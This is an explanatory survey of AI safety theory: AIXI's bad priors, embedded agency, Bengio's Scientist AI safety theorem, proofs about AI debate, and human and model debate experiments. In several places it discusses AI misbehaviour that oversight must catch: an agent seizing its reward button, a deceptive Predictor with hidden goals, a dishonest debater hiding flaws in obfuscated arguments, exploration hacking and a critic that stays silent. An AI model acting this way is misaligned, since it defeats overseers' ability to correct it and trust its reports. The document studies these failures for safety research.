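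where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 10-bit program counts 32 times as much as a 15-bit one. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. Programs that contradict the data drop out of the sum.

If a hypothesis starts with weight w, the mixture always assigns the data at least w times the probability that the hypothesis assigns. The reasoner therefore never does more than 10 bits worse than a 10-bit program at predicting the data, no matter how much data there is. The choice of U hardly matters, because one universal computer can simulate another with a translator program of fixed length.

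In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the method to an agent called AIXI. At each step the agent takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r. At step k, with m as the last step, AIXI chooses

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖ, rₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ, rₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q).

The brackets after each operator give the variables it ranges over. The last sum covers every program q that would produce exactly this sequence of observations and rewards in response to these actions, so it measures how plausible the sequence is. Multiplying this measure by the total reward and adding up the results gives an expected reward. The alternating sums and maxima mean that AIXI plans to choose the best action at every later step, after seeing what has happened.

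Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy (a rule for choosing actions) does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. AIXI also gets the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight.

### Universal computers that make AIXI fail

Anyone who wants a definite AIXI has to choose a particular universal computer. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that this choice, which hardly matters for prediction, can make AIXI behave arbitrarily badly. The gap therefore opens inside the theory, before anyone tries to build anything. Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, works like this:

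1. Pick any computable policy, however foolish.
2. Define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell.
3. Choose a universal computer on which this environment has a very short program, so that AIXI starts out, say, 99% sure of it.
4. As long as AIXI follows the policy, the threatening environment and the normal one predict the same observations, so AIXI stays 99% sure.
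5. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so deviating is worth at most about 0.01 on average. AIXI therefore keeps following the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than that.

If the policy predicts only every third bit correctly, AIXI will also get only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. Another choice of computer, called the indifference prior, makes all actions look equally good to an AIXI with a limited lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a choice that stops AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, from acting at all.

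The optimality theorems remain true but imply very little. AIXI has the highest intelligence score only if the score is defined using the same universal computer as AIXI, and for some universal computers, an agent that does nothing scores almost the maximum. Leike and Hutter also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for each policy there is an environment that rewards it and punishes policies that act differently.

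This result is weaker than the 1998 theorem about random oracles, in which one signature scheme fails with every hash function. AIXI fails with some universal computers, which Leike and Hutter call unnatural, but they report that the search for a natural one has not succeeded. Requiring that the computer can imitate a standard one with few extra bits does not exclude the dogmatic prior, whose computer needs only about seven in the example above. This requirement also leaves open which computer should be the standard.

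A predictor can recover from a bad start because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can help, for example by picking a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting on it. But a guarantee that depends on such exploration can be a poor basis for a safety proof. Leike and Hutter point out that one agent with this kind of guarantee has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

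### Agents inside the world they model

AIXI is also separate from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares it to Alexei, a video game player who sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. The paper contrasts him with Emmy, who, like any real robot or person, is part of the world she is trying to change. Several premises of the idealized proofs therefore do not hold for agents like Emmy.

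The first premise that fails is that outcomes are a function of the agent's action. AIXI's formula compares actions by plugging each one into the environment, but an agent inside the world may be able to deduce from its own code which action it will take, which makes it unclear what the other actions would lead to. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a program that can take either $5 or $10. It searches for proofs about what each choice yields, takes the $5 if it can prove that this yields more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "taking $5 yields $5, and taking $10 yields $0".

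1. If P has a proof, the program finds it and takes the $5.
2. P is then true. Its second half holds trivially, because the program never takes the $10.
3. A proof of P would therefore guarantee that P is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a statement for which one can prove this has a proof itself.
4. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.

More thinking makes this error more likely, and Demski and Garrabrant say that adding a little uncertainty often doesn't remove it.

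An agent inside the world is also smaller than the world, so we can no longer assume realizability, the premise that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. The bound on predictive loss holds without this premise, but few other guarantees do. Suppose a reasoner believes that a fair coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. Whenever heads are ahead by ten, it is 98% sure that the figure is 60%, and whenever tails are ahead by ten, it is 98% sure that the figure is 40%. Both happen infinitely often, so its beliefs never settle. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent may estimate hidden variables badly and fail to identify what causes what. Realizability can fail even for AIXI. No program can compute AIXI, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI.

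A reasoner of limited size also cannot be logically omniscient, meaning that it cannot know everything that follows from its beliefs. An agent might have the correct laws of physics and still be unable to work out what they imply. Standard Bayesian updating does not cover this case, because it requires the agent to know what probability each hypothesis gives to each observation.

Finally, AIXI's proofs assume that the agent stays the same and that rewards arrive from outside, but a real agent can be altered by the world or by its own actions. If people reward a real agent by pressing a button, it earns more reward by seizing the button than by pleasing them. Demski and Garrabrant describe a design by Daniel Dewey in which the agent judges plans by its present goals, which removes its reason to seize the button. If those goals refer to human preferences, though, the agent may still gain by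 changing the humans.

*Embedded Agency* is an informal survey. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to prove that these failures occur, mainly for a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

None of this shows that real agents will fail in these ways. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that people have no trouble taking the $10. But a theorem about AIXI gives little reason to expect real agents to succeed either. Faster computers would not change this, because an embedded agent faces harder versions of AIXI's problems and others that AIXI doesn't have at all.

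### The Scientist AI proposal

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his nonprofit LawZero want to avoid agents altogether where possible. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a team he led proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal argument that its central part, the Predictor, would be safe. The system has three stages:

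1. Software rewrites the training data to separate verified facts from things people said. A Flat Earth Society claim that the Earth is accelerating upward becomes the fact that the society said so in 2025. Whether the claim is true becomes a separate hypothesis.
2. A neural network learns to estimate P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D), the probability of a statement y in a context x. Here D is the fixed training data and P₀ is a prior that favors causal models with short descriptions, much as Solomonoff's does.
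3. A guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of some specified harm, compared with withholding it. (For a probability p, the log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p).) If the increase reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the answer.

The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it must not reward or select a Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. Bengio and colleagues state requirements for the rewriting software but do not give a finished algorithm.

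They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than an acceptable amount. To bound the chance that training produces one, they sort Predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from P. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network starts out random, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share within a band. Then

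probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R, and the overall probability is a weighted average of those shares. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the bound would be 1, which every probability satisfies. Bengio and colleagues state that neither number can be computed directly in practice, so the safety case depends on their informal arguments that both are small. LawZero announced the paper under the title *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which is a much stronger claim than this.

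### What the safety theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns only harm from hidden goals or similarly coordinated errors in the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from deliberate misuse, malicious queries, agents built on top of the Predictor, interactions among several Predictors, and mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They also assume that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the system toward harm.

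The theorem measures danger by P, the ideal reasoner's own probabilities, rather than by what would really happen. If the data does not reveal a hazard, a Predictor can count as safe and still cause harm. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not settle whether P reflects the relevant hazards.

The paper's accuracy argument assumes realizability, meaning that the prior allows at least one correct causal model. The paper defends this assumption by pointing out that the models can be programs of any length, which should cover every known scientific theory. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that the hypotheses don't include the truth. But it doesn't help a network that is too small to work out what the correct hypothesis implies, and the paper leaves measuring that error to future work.

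The dogmatic prior suggests another difficulty for the guardrail, which has to estimate what would happen if the system released a certain answer. Two causal models can agree on everything in the data and still disagree about this. Bengio and colleagues require future events to follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones, and suggest that the training data include small experiments in which predictions affect outcomes. This should help with familiar kinds of effects, but less with the effects of a system unlike any before it.

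The guardrail also checks answers one at a time. If each answer added 0.001 to the log-odds of a harm that starts at one in a million, the probability of harm would be about 2% after 10,000 answers. Bengio and colleagues therefore separately assume that a guardrail using P itself would keep the total risk acceptable.

### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues answer several objections, including that a system trained to predict well might learn to make the world more predictable, and so acquire goals that nobody gave it. They reply that training uses a fixed set of data, so the Predictor gains nothing by steering the world. They also state this condition mathematically, requiring training to treat two Predictors alike if they differ only by a swap of future outcomes that are indistinguishable under the prior.

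In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's forecasts influence the direction. A Predictor unaffected by such swaps cannot steer the number to +5 from every side, because any pull toward +5 comes with an equal pull toward −5. It could still steer the number to 0, which the swap leaves unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is strong and hard to test from outside. The condition would also rule out the ordinary commercial practice of choosing between versions by how well they performed after release.

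A second objection is that training might produce a deceptive Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues reply that serious harm needs many coordinated errors, which makes such Predictors extremely rare. They give the example of a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot, where a hypothetical harm requires 100 wrong safety judgments for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share making all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

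They present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But without independence the figure means little, just as 101 judges who learned from one textbook can all be wrong together. If one Predictor in 100,000 misunderstands what counts as severe harm, and this misunderstanding causes all 10,000 errors, the dangerous share is at least one in 100,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that widespread errors would raise the training loss and move the Predictor into another band. However, R is the largest share in any band, so moving dangerous Predictors elsewhere doesn't necessarily reduce it. A refined version of the theorem treats each band separately, but its authors note that dangerous Predictors can stop being rare if harmful errors lie along directions in which Predictors can vary a lot without raising the loss much. Researchers could refute the claim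 that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors within narrow bands, but a search that found none would not prove the claim.

Predictions can also change what they predict. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is low and a 95% chance if it is high, because a high forecast frightens depositors. Both 5% and 95% are then correct forecasts once published. Bengio and colleagues have the Predictor treat a published forecast as an outside intervention, and look for a value q that satisfies

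q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate and "do" marks the intervention. If several values qualify, separate code chooses between them by explicit, audited rules, such as preferring the less harmful one. If none does, the code picks the value that comes closest. Demski and Garrabrant describe a case of this last kind, in which a road crew sees every map of its planned route and builds so as to prove it wrong. Bengio and colleagues' solution still lets the system influence events, but it puts the choice where people can inspect it.

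The last major objection is that a model may contain knowledge that its answers do not reveal, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues make the Predictor reason through explicit statements in ordinary language, each with its own probability, so that people can ask whether a claim is true as well as who made it. Bengio presented this as enough for safety, without fully solving the problem of latent knowledge, in his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. The 2026 paper concedes that a network could have knowledge it cannot put into words, or produce coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. It again replies that such networks are rare, so this objection also depends on the size of C × R.

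The paper's appendix gives a simpler result for readers who doubt that C × R is small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches P, and the system becomes as safe as a guardrail that uses P itself. This result doesn't require a bound on C, but it guarantees nothing about a Predictor at any particular stage of training.

Outside critics have mostly addressed the 2025 proposal. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody can find the correct causal model from data without taking actions or making causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes usually come before effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The 2026 design also allows records of experiments in the training data and lets separate code run searches and use other tools, so the system doesn't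 have to rely on passive observation. This weakens the objection, though the Predictor still depends on someone else to choose informative experiments.

The post also argues that a Scientist AI, if asked how to cure cancer, might answer with a plan that includes building an AI agent to do it. Consequence-invariant training would not prevent this, because the plan could be an honest and accurate answer, so the guardrail would have to detect the danger.

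## Proofs that debate helps a weak judge find the truth

In the Scientist AI proposal, a predictor without goals checks the system's answers. Debate is another way to oversee an AI that knows more than its overseer, and it works by training a second AI to argue against the first. Theorists have proved that a judge who watches such a debate can correctly answer questions far too hard for the judge alone. Their proofs mostly assume that both AIs debate very well.

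### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, which favors honesty only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

They supported the proposal with an analogy to computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. In the analogy, the judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means it stays usable as questions get longer. Without a debate, this judge can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check, such as large sudoku puzzles. With two perfect debaters, it can handle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with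 a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes NP and is probably much larger.

Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a computation with a million steps:

1. The debater defending the result states what the computer's memory contained halfway through.
2. The opponent says which half contains an error.
3. They repeat this for the chosen half. After 20 rounds only one step remains, and the judge checks it.

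If the result is wrong, at least one half contains an error, so an honest opponent can always choose a half that does. If the result is right and the defender reports the memory truthfully, the last step will be correct whatever the opponent chooses. The judge does almost none of the computation, but an honest debater may have to do all of it.

### Why one AI is not enough

In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that a polynomial-time judge can solve any problem in PSPACE with the help of just one untrusted prover. Theorists write this result as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs. If it applied to human judges, there would be much less reason to train a second AI to debate the first.

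Shamir's proof needs a complete mathematical description of the computation. The prover turns the computation into polynomials, and the judge evaluates them at random points, where a false claim almost certainly gives the wrong value. This doesn't work if some steps of the computation are human judgments. A person can say whether clause 12 of a contract is fair, but most points in the polynomial version don't correspond to any clause, so a person can't say what the values there should be.

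Theorists therefore model human judgment as an oracle that the AIs and the judge can all query. A theorem relativizes if it stays true when every party can query the same oracle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE does not relativize. It is false with probability 1 when the oracle is random. The debate result does relativize, because the halving argument doesn't depend on how the oracle works, and the last remaining step can be a question for a person. A theorist who modeled the human judge as a known program would have concluded that one AI is enough, and that conclusion would not have transferred to people.

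Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, report that the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute considers relativization necessary for any interactive proof result to be relevant to AI safety. They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover system relativizes for all computations. The difficulty comes from computations whose output depends on every oracle answer. For example, if the output is whether a 1,000-clause contract has an even number of fair clauses, one false answer changes it, so the judge would have to check all 1,000 answers.

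However, Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough if the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same when a small share of the oracle's answers change. If a cheating prover has to falsify at least 1% of the answers to change the output, about 460 random checks will catch a false one with 99% probability, however many answers there are. The full protocol also has to check that the prover asked the right questions. They argue that computations relying on human judgment should be robust because people make mistakes. The judge needs only one query if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. A database can be put into this form, but there is no obvious reason to think that human judgment has it.

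They avoid debate because it assumes two AIs of equal ability, one of which is truthful. The 2023 theorem by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras partly addresses this objection.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In the 2018 model, an honest debater might need an exponential number of steps. Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 model, limits honest debaters to polynomial time and gives the judge far less. One debater, the proposer, argues that the answer to a question is yes, and the other, the critic, disputes it. The definition has two parts:

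- **Completeness:** if the answer is yes, an honest proposer wins with probability at least c, whatever the critic does.
- **Soundness:** if the answer is no, a dishonest proposer wins against an honest critic with probability at most s.

Here c is above one half and s is below it. One side has to be honest, but it doesn't need to match the computing power of the dishonest side, which may be unlimited.

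If people always gave the same answer to the same question, a simple protocol would work. The proposer writes out every step of an argument, the critic points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. If the conclusion is false, at least one step is wrong, and an honest critic can find it by redoing the work. The judge needs at most one human judgment, however long the argument is.

Real people disagree with one another, so the main theorem treats each human answer as random. The protocol becomes:

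1. At each step, the proposer states a probability p that a person would answer yes.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. Adding the two and dropping any whole-number part gives a result that neither debater controls.
3. The proposer records a yes if the result is at most p, and a no otherwise.
4. The critic can stop the debate at any step and dispute p. The judge then collects r human answers to that question. The proposer loses if the share of yes answers differs from p by 1/(4d) or more, and otherwise wins.
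5. If the critic never objects, the last recorded answer is the verdict.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI, the proposer, that reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Suppose the proposer leaves out one study and states a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the critic objects, human raters examine the study, and the proposer wins if close to three quarters of them find a clear flaw.

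The theorem gives c = 3/5 and s = 2/5. Repeating the debate improves these odds. The majority verdict of 101 debates would be right about 98% of the time, by the same calculation as for 101 independent judges.

The settings d and r depend on how sensitive the computation is to small changes in the human answers. A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing the probabilities of the human answers by at most δ changes the probability of the final output by less than K × δ. Without a limit on K, a dishonest proposer could misstate each probability by an amount too small for the judge to notice, and the errors could add up to a wrong verdict.

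Suppose a contract passes only if a person approves each of its 100 clauses. Lowering the probability of each approval from 100% to 99.7% lowers the contract's chance of passing from 100% to 74%. K must be at least the ratio of these two changes, 26 points to 0.3, so it is at least 86. The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K², so the theorem saves work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps.

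Brown-Cohen and colleagues also verified this theorem in Lean, which they say they did mainly to learn the language. The Lean version draws its random numbers from an outside source and uses different constants. They advise readers who are unsure which constants are right to trust the ones in Lean. The Lean proof does not show whether people behave like the oracle.

### Twenty million answers to one question

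The published protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, and r to 192 × d² × log 100. In the favorable case where K is 1, d is 150. The proof uses natural logarithms, so

r = 192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

If the critic objects, the judge needs about 20 million human answers to a single question. At ten seconds each, these would take one person about 28 years of full-time work. Taking the majority result of 101 debates could require two billion answers. For the contract with 100 clauses, r is about 150 billion, although a person could cover the whole contract with 100 answers.

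For a fixed K, the number of answers needed does not grow with the length of the task, as the theorem states. The constants are not optimized, because the theorem concerns only how that number grows. Better constants would reduce it, but the judge has to measure a share of human opinion to within 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. By the standard formula for opinion polls, a standard error that small takes about 90,000 answers when opinion is evenly split. An AI trained to imitate human raters could supply 20 million answers cheaply, but the oracle would then include the AI's errors in imitating them.

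*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) later gave a far smaller number. It counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. The proposer writes down the output of every gate in a circuit, and the critic names one whose output is wrong. The judge reads that gate's number, its claimed output and its two inputs, which takes about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates. The paper proves that PSPACE/poly, a slight extension of PSPACE, contains exactly the problems for which this count grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

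They estimate that the judge needs around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however hard the problem is. Their theorem supports this figure if the judge's checking circuit is about as large as the input. If the circuit's size were the square of the input's, the bound would still be only about 43 queries.

The gap between 20 and 20 million comes mainly from how the judge is modeled. In the 2026 paper, the judge is a program that never errs, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens with human value judgments, limited debaters or real language models. Their result is good evidence that reading the debate doesn't have to be the bottleneck, but it doesn't reduce the number of people needed to settle a disputed matter of opinion.

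### What the theorem assumes about people and training

The 2023 theorem assumes that people are right on average, meaning that a process in which they answered every question would usually reach the correct conclusion. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, states this premise more generally as the assumption that running the full process would give a safe answer but would take too many resources. If 70% of people misread a certain kind of evidence, the protocol requires an honest proposer to state 70%, and the judge will confirm that figure however many people answer. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists systematic human error among the open problems for debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras asked in 2023 whether debate could work when the oracle is wrong on some questions.

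The proof also assumes that each human answer is an independent draw, but the answers of the judges who learned from one textbook were not independent. If people's answers had an average correlation of 0.01, then by the formula for the effective number of judges, 20 million answers would be worth about 100 independent ones. An estimate of an evenly split opinion from 100 independent answers has a standard error of five percentage points, about 30 times the protocol's tolerance.

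Honest debaters must be able to predict these answers. When K is 1, the proposer in the proof estimates each probability to within 1/1,200, or less than a tenth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate what AI systems can do, and they leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

Finally, the theorem shows that some honest strategy wins more often than not, but training still has to find it. One obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a debater withholds its best answers so that training cannot reinforce them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, therefore treat adequate exploration as a separate requirement. After training, users would trust the proposer's output without asking a person whenever the critic raised no objection, so a critic that had learned to stay silent would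 let every error through, and the failure could go unnoticed.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The 2023 protocol requires the proposer to write out an argument that people could check in full. For a large piece of software, the proposer would have to document how and why every part works. The debaters could avoid most of this work by splitting the claim into subclaims and arguing only about the one the critic challenges, as in the halving argument. But a dishonest proposer could then hide an error from an opponent with limited computing power.

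Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and the proposer claims that x is prime. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows this is false. The proposer still divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false, but finding a false one means factoring x, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on an ordinary computer. If the critic has to guess among ten intervals at each of ten levels, with a single factor to find, the chance of finding it is one in ten billion.

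Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after such arguments had come up in experiments. The problem does not arise in the 2018 theorem because the theorem assumes perfect debaters, who can factor x.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw:

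1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator states how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. The prover chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The debate continues with that subclaim in the same way, until a person judges the last one.

The prover scores points in a round when the estimator's next probabilities, or finally the person's judgment, differ from the earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted. In the large-number example, the estimator can give each of the 100 intervals a 1% chance of containing the factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will almost certainly choose an interval without one, where the estimator is off by only one percentage point. After another split into 100, the error is a hundredth of a percentage point. The prover scores almost nothing,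 and the estimator wins without locating the flaw.

This makes an honest prover's task harder, because an estimator could defeat a true claim by rating many subclaims slightly too low. The protocol guarantees an honest prover a positive score only if the argument is stable. A way of splitting a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

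For example, suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of the studies find this. Overturning the majority would take errors in 50 of the 200, so each of those studies would need a 25% chance of being wrong, which makes the claim 4-stable. A mathematical proof with 300 steps is much more fragile, because a single wrong step invalidates it. If one random step is wrong, each step has a 1 in 300 chance of being the wrong one, but the proof is certain to fail, so ρ is 300.

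An estimator can beat a false argument even if the argument is unstable, so instability does not help a dishonest prover. However, the protocol also rejects true claims when the prover cannot find a stable argument for them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use this protocol only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

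The guarantee holds on average over questions, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict on a particular one. It also depends on an estimator that may be hard to obtain. The bound on the computation the estimator needs includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims per round, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof shows that a good estimator exists by constructing one, but nobody can run the construction because each step uses the true answers. Training would have to find the estimator some other way.

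A 2025 preprint of this work had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others), but the proof needed each subclaim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are coauthors of the July 2026 version. Like the flaw in the encryption standard OCB2, this was an error in the proof rather than a failure of transfer.

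### What a correct verdict leaves open

All these theorems are about whether the judge reaches the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win with many arguments, and can choose among them for reasons unrelated to the question. An AI arguing correctly that a bridge is unsafe might choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, although nobody asked about the cause.

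Holland and colleagues proved that in the 2023 protocol, choices too small to affect the verdict can together reveal a lot about an unrelated matter over a long debate. The 2023 theorem remains true because it never covered what else the judge might learn. They also propose having the critic look for persistent patterns across many rounds. This limits the strategy they studied but gives the judge more work, and it does not guarantee that a debate reveals nothing about unrelated matters.

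### Guarantees or analogies

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) extended the 2018 analysis to several other oversight methods, and readers of the post disagreed about what such proofs establish. One objected that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Debate with perfect play would solve such problems (assuming, as most theorists do, that PSPACE is larger than P). On this view, nobody can build the perfect players, so safety arguments about them do not show that the systems people can build are safe.

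Another reader replied that the 2018 paper used a polynomial-time judge only to build intuition. Human abilities do not match P anyway, since a person can solve small examples of problems thought to lie outside P but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, which is a problem in P. The same reader still found it useful to know what would happen with perfect play, and trusted learning algorithms more when someone had proved that they would reach the best strategy given unlimited resources. Hubinger described the proofs as "something like analogies" that help compare the proposals' theoretical power.

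The proofs have been useful as analogies. Relativization explains why a second AI might be needed, and the stability condition identifies claims that debate may handle badly. The objection about impossible machines is also weaker against the 2023 theorem, whose honest debaters run in polynomial time. The worry about imperfect play remains. One commenter on Hubinger's post accepted that arguments about perfect play may not carry over to real models, and concluded that researchers need guarantees that hold without perfect play.

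The prover–estimator theorem gives a limited guarantee of this kind, because it still holds when the debaters fall slightly short of their best strategies. Suppose ρ is 4, the debate has five levels, and we want the prover to answer at least 90% of questions correctly. The theorem then applies only if neither debater could raise its average score by more than about 5 millionths of a point by playing better. An honest prover's guaranteed score in this game is about 250 millionths of a point.

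## What happened when debate was tried with real judges and models

The theorems about debate assume that both debaters play close to their best strategies and that the judge is right on average. Researchers have tested these assumptions with language models and people. They have also tested whether a model trained on a judge's verdicts learns more when a second AI argues against it.

### Small models that did not learn to debate

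In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on the prover–estimator protocol, in which a prover splits a claim into subclaims and an estimator states how likely each one is to be true. The claims were answers to multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. Both players started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters, and Guan and Hou repeated the experiment with models of 3 and 8 billion. Two larger AI models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the last subclaim in place of a person.

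The estimator's reward was −(y − p)², where p is the probability it gave that a subclaim was true, and y is 1 if the subclaim was true and 0 if it was false. Always answering 50% earns −0.25, so a useful estimator has to score higher than that on average. The prover earned rewards for finding subclaims the estimator had misjudged and for splits that led to correct final answers.

Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's average reward was mostly zero or below, and a measure of how far the prover's behavior had moved from the original model's hardly changed. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the last subclaim had little to do with the one before it, and the estimator's probabilities were near 50% at every level. Guan and Hou write that the theory's assumptions "systematically break down". The estimates were poorly calibrated,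 the subclaims drifted away from the original claim, and the AI judges' verdicts were noisy.

The experiment can't show that these failures are structural and not a result of small scale, as they also claim. The prover was due for an update only once every five rounds, or about 20 times in a run of 100 rounds, and the largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds. Because the prover barely changed, we can infer little from these runs about the effects of longer training. The debates were also shallow, and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw, so the study didn't test the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

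The result does show that rewards that favor honesty in theory can be too weak a signal for a small model to learn from. The signal was too weak even though the estimator learned from a label for every subclaim, and nobody would have those labels for questions whose answers people can't check.

### People as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether debate can correct a judge's mistaken beliefs in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments such as 3D-printed organs and mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in a pair, taking three short turns each. The human judges were not experts, and about half started with a false belief about the general topic.

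The study analyzed 507 human judgments across five conditions. In the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) before the debate to 57.6% (53 of 92) after it (p = 0.028). In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single AI argued for an assigned answer, which might be false, while the judge asked it questions. Accuracy there was essentially unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

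The theorems require the judge to be right more often than wrong, so the final accuracy matters more for them than the improvement. With 92 people, the margin of error around 57.6% is about ten percentage points, so that figure alone doesn't rule out random guessing. A larger pool, which included people who had watched a debate before discussing it in groups, was right 61.3% of the time, which is better evidence that judges beat chance. Within this pool, judgments with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, so an overseer could gain accuracy by discarding the less confident ones.

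These judges read a whole debate and chose a side, whereas people in the 2023 theorem answer only one narrow question. The experiment therefore bears more directly on the original hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie than on the theorem. The questions were simple and factual, and no domain experts had verified the statements.

People make a more worrying error when they check an AI's answer without an opponent's help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and the constructed language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it.

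Half of the participants also received research suggestions from GPT-4, which didn't help. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Someone who had accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 human turns, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one, and accuracy was highest when people didn't consult the model at all. This suggests that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy raises scores, but it provides no oversight on questions where only the model knows the answer.

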